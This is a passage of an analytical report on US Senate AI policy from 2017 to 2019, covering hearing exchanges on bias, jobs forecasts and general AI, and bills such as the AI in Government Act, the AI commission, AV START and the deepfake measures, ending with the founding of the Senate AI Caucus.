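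Castro offered two other ways to deal with bias, but neither solves Schatz's problem. The first was competition. If a lender's algorithm turns down minority applicants who have good credit, another lender can profit by accepting them, but a police department has no competitors. The second was for regulators to examine a system's outcomes instead of its code. This is generally a better idea, but the program in Schatz's loop would pass a test that checks predictions against later arrests.

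Schatz told Felten he doubted that "we can program our way out of that." Felten largely agreed, saying that technology could provide the means of control but institutions would have to use them. By the end of the exchange, the two men agreed more than Felten's opening statement had suggested, but Felten had not said which institutions needed new powers.

### The 47 percent

Young asked the panel which claims about AI and jobs were alarmist. Castro named a study by two Oxford researchers, which he said had found that 47 percent of American jobs "would be eliminated by I think it was 2025 or 2030." He called its method flawed.

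The study is a 2013 working paper, *The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. With machine learning researchers, they used their own judgment to decide whether computer-controlled equipment could do every task in each of 70 occupations. They then took nine scores for each occupation, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, from a database built for the Labor Department. They fitted a statistical model to the scores and judgments, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of American workers.

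Castro was wrong about some of this and right about some of it:

- Frey and Osborne did not predict that 47 percent of jobs would disappear.
  - They wrote that these jobs were "potentially automatable" and made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." That would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance.
  - In his written testimony, Castro was more careful and said the jobs "could" go.
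- They set no firm date. They wrote of an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two," which from 2013 would mean 2023 to 2033.
- Castro said that the study was not peer reviewed, which was out of date. A journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, had accepted it in August 2016, as the Oxford page for Frey and Osborne (2016), *The future of employment*, records.
- He also mocked the study for including barbers, and here he had a point. Frey and Osborne's appendix gives barbers a probability of 0.80, slightly above the 0.79 for drivers of heavy trucks.
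- In writing, he accused the authors of assuming that no new job replaces a lost one. They made no such assumption, since they looked only at which existing jobs machines could take over.

Castro missed a better objection. Frey and Osborne judged by eye only the occupations they felt most confident about. They judged that waiters were not automatable, but their model gave waiters a 0.94 probability of being automatable. They welcomed such differences as corrections of likely mistakes, but in this case the model seems more likely to have been wrong. They also reported that the model accurately reproduced their judgments across the 70 occupations, which shows that the judgments were consistent, not that they were correct.

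Peters had challenged Castro on jobs earlier in the hearing. He said that enthusiasts play down technology's effect on employment, frightened people exaggerate it, and the truth is somewhere in between. He was more concerned about people who kept their jobs. A few large companies were taking a growing share of many industries, which he thought held down wages and discouraged new businesses, and AI could speed up this concentration because it requires a lot of capital.

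Castro replied that Amazon used AI more than anyone and was growing faster than anyone. He added that occupations were changing more slowly than at any time in 165 years, so fears of upheaval were misplaced. Peters considered this slow pace bad news, saying that many economists blamed a less dynamic economy for rising inequality. When Espinel expressed hope that small businesses would get to use AI too, Peters answered that a "mom-and-pop store" could not have a system like Amazon's, and admitted that he had no solution.

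Peters could have cited the study that Castro was attacking, in which Frey and Osborne found that the occupations most exposed to automation tended to pay less and employ people with less education. Even if Castro was right that new jobs would replace the old ones, the workers who had to change jobs would mostly be those who could least afford to.

The other senators who raised jobs asked mainly about skills. Espinel cited a Labor Department forecast of 1.4 million computing jobs by 2020, with only 400,000 computer science students to fill them. She wanted better vocational training, and Gil promoted an IBM program that combined high school with community college. Felten said the harder questions were about displaced adults, and he wanted good data on which retraining programs worked. This only partly answered Nelson's 2016 question about people who lose a whole occupation.

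### "20-plus years"

Moran asked Felten whether general AI was "more like a James Bond movie than where we are today." Felten agreed that it was. He said he couldn't rule out general AI in the far future, but that the agenda should be based on narrow AI. In his written testimony, he said policy should focus on narrow AI for "at least the next decade" because there was no clear technical path to general AI.

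Cruz then quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and supersede humanity, and asked again when Skynet would go online. "Hopefully never," Felten said, and Cruz told him that was the right answer. Felten argued that virtually everyone in the field thought such scenarios were far off, and that the people most involved in the research tended to be the most skeptical. He added that the risks of existing AI were "baby versions" of the risks of general AI, so sensible policies for the present would also serve as practice for a distant future.

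Gil agreed, and said that practitioners would put general AI "20-plus years out," which he described as scientists' "code word for saying we just don't know." He concluded that letting such a hypothetical guide policy would be a mistake.

His conclusion doesn't follow. If nobody knows when general AI will arrive, it might arrive late or early. Earlier in the hearing, Gil had told Young that general AI was "decades away at best," which would have been a reason to wait, but a person who doesn't know the date can't know that it is decades away. The lack of a known path was some, though not very strong, evidence for a long wait. Felten himself had written that the progress of the previous decade was "unexpected." Congress took three more years to create even an advisory committee, so a plan to act once general AI looked close could easily have failed.

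Felten's second argument is better because it doesn't depend on a date. Making developers prove that a system is reliable, for instance, is useful practice for any future system. But some dangers might have no early version to practice on, and Hawking's self-improving machine had no obvious counterpart among the products of 2017. Practice also requires someone to make policies, and Felten had just advised the senators that AI needed no special rules.

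The 2016 panel also thought general AI was distant, but its members described research on the problem and urged people to start early. In 2017, nobody asked the senators to do anything about it. Gil called it an important subject for universities to study, and Castro wrote that machines able to fully mimic the human brain would exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future.

### The forecasts in late 2026

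Most of the forecast periods have not ended. Felten's decade runs until December 2027, Frey and Osborne's second decade until 2033, and Accenture's growth forecast, whose figures Young repeated at the hearing, until 2035. In 2016 Brockman gave a range of ten to a hundred years for general AI, and the low end of that range passed on November 30, 2026.

The witnesses' description of narrow AI became outdated much sooner. Castro had used the example of Apple's Siri, whose algorithms could understand a voice command but not analyze a medical record. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than five years after the hearing, and a single model of that kind can translate, write software and discuss a diagnosis. People still dispute whether the much stronger models of late 2026 count as general AI. Either way, a policy designed only for single-purpose tools would have been out of date well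 before Felten's decade ended. The low end of Brockman's range now looks like a better forecast than Gil's "decades away at best."

The jobs forecasts are harder to judge. The mass unemployment that Castro dismissed has not happened, but this doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what machines could do, not what employers would do. They do seem to have been wrong in expecting machines to replace drivers and office clerks first, and in thinking creative and highly paid work was safest. Most heavy trucks still have drivers, while AI has become good at writing, illustration and programming.

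## Which other AI measures did senators pursue before the caucus was founded?

Brian Schatz wanted something stronger than Cantwell's advisory committee. He told the December 2017 hearing that the government should not use AI it cannot explain. EPIC reported that he announced that month that he would introduce a bill to create an independent AI commission. Its mission would have been to "ensure that AI is adopted in the best interests of the public," according to R Street Institute's *Washington’s growing AI anxiety*. R Street doubted that Congress would accept the commission and argued that universities and philanthropies could do some of the same work without a new law or public money.

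### From a commission to a lab

Nine months later, on September 26, 2018, Schatz introduced the AI in Government Act (S. 3502), which he sponsored with Cory Gardner (R-CO), Rob Portman (R-OH) and Kamala Harris (D-CA). It would have set up an Emerging Technology Policy Lab rather than a commission. The lab would have been part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and technology services for the rest of the government.

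The summary in LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2018* (2018) gives the lab two jobs. It would have helped to ensure that the government's own use of emerging technologies was "in the best interest of the public," and it would have made agencies more competent and consistent when they wrote rules. A post on Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, lists three more parts of the bill:

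- an advisory board on AI policy for government agencies
- an instruction to the White House budget office to plan for AI in its strategy for federal data
- an instruction to the government's personnel office to identify the skills that AI work requires, and to create or update a job category for it

The lab proposal kept the commission's phrase about the public's best interest but applied it more narrowly. Schatz's commission was to look after the adoption of AI in general, while the lab would have been part of an agency and dealt mainly with what agencies bought and used. The commission could have told Congress that the private sector needed new rules, but the lab could have influenced private companies only by advising agencies that already regulated them.

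Schatz doesn't seem to have explained the change, but the smaller plan was easier to support. R Street, Microsoft, Intel, BSA and the think tank where Castro worked all endorsed it, according to R Street Institute's *Schatz, Gardner Introduce Legislation To Improve Federal Government’s Use Of Artificial Intelligence*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also endorsed it. Big Island Now, a Hawaii news site, quoted Microsoft's Fred Humphries as saying the lab and the board were fundamental to making policy on uses of AI "like facial recognition." Intel's representative was more interested in cutting waste.

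The sponsors also gave different reasons. Schatz, who had warned in 2017 against a careless race, now spoke of "the global competitive edge in AI." Harris wanted to protect people from risks "such as biases in AI." Portman mentioned benefits and pitfalls but did not specify the pitfalls.

The bill died in the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The same four senators tried again in 2019 with a more demanding version, as Data Foundation's *Data Coalition Supports Bipartisan AI Bill* records. The outline in Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Government Act of 2019 Section-by-Section* (2019) replaces the lab with an AI Center of Excellence, also in GSA, and adds duties for every agency:

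1. The budget office would tell agencies how to identify and reduce bias and other unintended effects, and give them a template for a governance plan.
2. Each agency would review its uses of AI and pick out the high-priority ones.
3. It would publish a plan for governing them, take comments online and at public hearings, and update the plan every year.

This came much closer to what Schatz had asked for at the hearing, since a city or a citizen can't question an undisclosed system. It still did not bar agencies from using systems they couldn't explain. The center and its advisory board would have closed after five years.

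A later version, without an independent commission, became law in December 2020, three years after Schatz's announcement. According to Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill To Improve Federal Government's Use Of*, congressional leaders had put it into a "must-pass government funding deal." The Senate AI Caucus's page, Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *artificial intelligence caucus*, describes it as the first bill to set rules for the government's own use of AI and credits it with creating the Center of Excellence.

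### The commission that became law

Congress created an independent commission on AI and national security in 2018, though Schatz was not its sponsor. Joni Ernst (R-IA) and Catherine Cortez Masto (D-NV) introduced the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 2806) on May 9, 2018. Ernst chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats, and Cortez Masto sat on the Commerce Committee.

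Senators Cortez Masto and Ernst, who introduced a 2018 bill to prepare the U.S. for advances in AI, both named China as a rival, and Ernst added Russia (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Ernst Introduce Bill to Prepare U.S. for Advances in Artificial*, 2018). Cortez Masto also wanted "guardrails" so that the government would use AI responsibly.

The *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2018) would have created a 15-member commission. The Secretary of Defense would have appointed two members, the Secretary of Commerce one, and the leading Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees the other twelve. Either the chair or the vice chair had to come from national security, and the other had to be an economist or an expert on the US economy. The commission could have spent up to $10 million of the Pentagon's money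 and would have closed on October 1, 2020.

The commission's list of subjects was broad for a national security body. It began with competitiveness and technological advantage, and also included displaced workers and their retraining, privacy, copyright, and police use of AI. On military AI, the commission was to consider the laws of war and "escalation dynamics," meaning the ways AI could make a conflict grow.

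S. 2806 never left the Commerce Committee. On August 13, however, the president signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, and section 1051 of that act created a commission with the same name, the same closing date and much of the same list. Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2018* says that Congress incorporated the bill and its House counterpart, H.R. 5356, into the act. The drafters made it narrower in at least three places:

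- Purpose
  - The Senate bill spoke of the country's "national and economic security needs."
  - The law speaks of its "national security and defense needs," in the words that NSCAI's *The Final Report* quotes as the commission's mandate.
- Ethics
  - The Senate bill covered future uses of AI in general.
  - The law covers future uses related to national security and defense, according to a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018).
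- Sharing of training data
  - The Senate bill covered all related industries that depend on data.
  - The law covers only those in national security and defense.

Worker displacement seems to have lost ground as well. The summary of the act by Inside Global Tech (2018) includes AI's effect on American labor but does not mention retraining. (It also describes cabinet secretaries and committee leaders as the commission's members, when their role was to appoint the members.)

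Ernst and Cortez Masto may deserve less credit for the law than the tracker implies. Bill Sponsor's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) reproduces the version of the defense act that the Senate passed on June 18. That version lists no AI commission in its table of contents, and its section 1051 is about recruiting costs, so the commission must have come from the House or from the final negotiations between the chambers. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) calls Representative Elise Stefanik (R-NY) the key lawmaker behind it. She chaired the House counterpart of Ernst's subcommittee.

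The commission published NSCAI's *Interim Report* and, after Congress gave it more time, a 16-chapter final report in March 2021. Its members included Horvitz, Moore and Chien, three of the four witnesses at Cruz's 2016 hearing. NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* says Congress gave the commission a mission "to maintain the United States' advantage" in AI.

Some of its advice quickly became law. According to the caucus's page, the defense act of January 2021 adopted the recommendations on AI training for the military. Later, Martin Heinrich (D-NM) and Portman announced a bill to carry out recommendations from the final report. In an announcement from Heinrich's office, they described it and a companion measure as supporting long-term investment in AI ethics and safety research, among other aims.

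### The Pentagon's duties

The other AI section of the defense act, section 238, told the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI and get the technology into use. This one did come through the Senate, whose June bill had a very similar text as section 226. Under the law, the Secretary of Defense had a year to put a senior official in charge, while the Senate would have allowed 180 days. The official had to:

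- write a strategic plan for developing and adopting AI
- work with companies, universities and nonprofit research institutions
- help the Pentagon assess threats from other countries' AI
- decide which AI work should be classified
- help develop ethical and legal policies for AI used in operations
- study the future of AI in defense

The Senate's text lists the duty on ethics eighth of nine items under the heading "Acceleration of development and fielding of artificial intelligence." It doesn't specify what the policies should contain or set a standard that a system must meet before troops use it. Still, it partially answered Schatz's question about who was deciding how the military would use autonomous weapons, because it required at least one named official to work on the policy.

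The Senate's bill also required the Defense Intelligence Agency to compare American AI with that of the country's adversaries, including spending, research and deployment plans. *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018), from the defense think tank CNAS, identified three concerns in the act's AI sections: partnerships with companies, ethics, and competition with China.

### Self-driving cars

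The AV START Act (S. 1885) was the only one of these measures that would have regulated what AI companies sold to the public. John Thune (R-SD), who chaired the Commerce Committee, wrote it with Gary Peters, and the committee approved it unanimously on October 4, 2017. By then the House had passed its own bill, which would have let each carmaker sell up to 100,000 self-driving cars a year, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Bill Hits Dead End In U.S. Senate*.

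Both bills addressed a problem with federal safety standards, which were written for cars with human drivers. A car without a steering wheel could break these rules however well it drove. The Senate bill would have made it easier to exempt self-driving cars from such standards. In return, manufacturers would have had to report to the Transportation Department on how they had dealt with safety. Federal law would also have overridden many state rules on how the cars performed.

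Each part of this bargain had opponents:

- Safety standards
  - Consumer Federation of America (2018) complained in a letter to senators that the cars would not have to meet all existing standards. About 37,000 people had died on American roads in 2017, and the letter argued that Congress should require proven safety technology in all new cars first.
  - In a joint statement with other safety groups, Consumer Reports (2018) objected that the bill did not make the department finish even one minimum standard for self-driving systems. They wanted standards for cybersecurity and electronics, and a "vision test" to show that a car can see what is around it.
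- State rules
  - Dianne Feinstein (D-CA), whose state already regulated the cars, told Bloomberg in December 2017 that she did not want "untested autonomous vehicles on the freeways," as Reason magazine reported.
- Lawsuits
  - Trial lawyers wanted to preserve people's right to sue under state law, and to stop companies from forcing them into private arbitration. The lawyers' association said it could support a redraft on these points, but the title of Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* suggests that the peace did not last.

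In March 2018 Feinstein, Kirsten Gillibrand (D-NY), Ed Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Tom Udall published a letter against the bill, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018). Markey, Blumenthal and Udall sat on the committee that had approved the bill. The same month, an Uber test car in autonomous mode, with a human driver on board to take over, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

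Thune said the death showed that Congress needed to update the rules and direct manufacturers to address safety, as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, while opponents took it as proof that the cars were not ready. Neither inference is very strong. The bill had not caused the crash, since companies were already testing under state rules, and a reporting duty might not have prevented it. But one death during testing was a good reason to ask for evidence before thousands of exempted cars went on sale. Critics wanted that evidence to come from tests rather than the reports the bill would have required.

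The five senators kept the bill off the floor for the rest of the year. Supporters redrafted it and hoped to attach it to a year-end spending bill, but this also failed, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018). "You can put a nail in that coffin," Thune said on December 19. *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (Dodge, 2018) attributed the failure to Democrats' objections over privacy, safety and preemption.

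### Bots and deepfakes

Two bills from 2018 dealt with online deception. One was Feinstein's Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act (S. 3127), introduced in June. It would have required social media companies to make users disclose automated accounts that pose as people, and would have restricted political campaigns' use of such accounts. The bill died in the Commerce Committee.

Ben Sasse (R-NE) introduced the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act (S. 3805) on December 21, 2018, a day before the government shut down. Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019) called it the first of its kind. U.S. Congress' *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018* (2018) defines a deepfake as a recording or image that a reasonable observer would wrongly take for an authentic record of what someone said or did. The bill would have made it a crime to create a deepfake for distribution, or knowingly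 distribute one, intending to facilitate another crime or a civil wrong. The maximum sentence would have been two years in prison, or ten if the fake could be expected to affect an election, other government proceedings or foreign relations, or to facilitate violence.

The bill's definition did not mention AI, so a photograph altered by hand could qualify. This is sensible, because the victim suffers the same harm either way. But the bill applied only to people who were already helping someone break the law or commit a civil wrong, and it did not cover the companies that made the software. It had no cosponsors, and the Senate took no action after sending it to the Judiciary Committee.

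### Why did the defense measures pass first?

The table gives the main frame of each measure, meaning the kind of problem that its text or its sponsors emphasized most.

| Measure | Date | Senate sponsors | Main frame | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV START Act (S. 1885) | Committee vote, October 2017 | Thune, Peters | Safety | No floor vote |
| National Security Commission on AI Act (S. 2806) | May 2018 | Ernst, Cortez Masto | Competitiveness and national security | Died in committee, but a narrower version became law in August 2018 as section 1051 |
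| Pentagon duties (section 238) | Senate vote, June 2018 | Part of the Senate's defense bill | Military use | Law, August 2018 |
| Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act (S. 3127) | June 2018 | Feinstein | Online deception | Died in committee |
| AI in Government Act (S. 3502) | September 2018 | Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Harris | The government's ability to use AI well | Died in committee, but a later version became law in December 2020 |
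| Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act (S. 3805) | December 2018 | Sasse | Fraud | Died in committee |

Jobs, the subject of the hardest questions in 2016, are not the main frame of any of them.

It fairly clearly mattered which larger bill a measure could join. The commission is the best evidence, because Congress considered it in two forms at once. The stand-alone bill failed, while the version in the defense act became law within about three months. The AI in Government Act also failed alone but passed as part of a funding deal. The caucus's page credits 15 laws to its work and describes four of them, all of which passed inside either the defense act of January 2021 or that same funding deal. One of the four, on deepfakes, only required the Department of Homeland Security to report on the threat and did not create a crime.

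But AV START's supporters could not attach their bill to a larger one, probably because it had determined opponents. It affected an industry, state governments and people's right to sue, whereas the defense sections gave orders only to the government. This inference doesn't explain everything, since Cantwell's committee and Schatz's lab would not have regulated companies either. Schatz's bill had only about three months before the Congress ended, but Cantwell's had more than a year.

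Two other explanations are plausible but harder to support. Ernst and Stefanik, who backed the commission, both chaired subcommittees of the committees that write the defense act, which must have helped. Fear of China may have helped too, but sponsors of the stalled bills also talked about competitiveness, so that argument was clearly not enough to pass a bill. No public account seems to explain why the negotiators accepted the commission and narrowed its task.

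### The caucus

Heinrich and Portman announced the Senate AI Caucus on March 13, 2019, a date confirmed by Aviation Week's *Two U.S. Senators Create Artificial Intelligence Caucus*. It began with three Democrats and three Republicans, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Five of the six had worked on the measures above:

- Portman, Schatz and Gardner had sponsored the AI in Government Act
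- Ernst had sponsored the commission bill
- Peters had written AV START with Thune
- Heinrich had sponsored none of them

The caucus was meant to connect senators and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. It was also meant to complement the American AI Initiative, launched in February, in which the White House told federal agencies to prioritize AI research and development. Heinrich spoke of "the enormous potential of AI" and of striking the right balance in developing it. Portman called AI "a mix of promise and pitfall." The caucus's page now describes the aim as balancing risks and rewards to keep the economy competitive "while maintaining important ethical standards."

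The caucus's first six members included none of the three senators behind the FUTURE of AI Act, though Young joined later. They also didn't include Harris or Cortez Masto, who had cosponsored two of the other bills, or any of the five senators who had held up AV START over safety.
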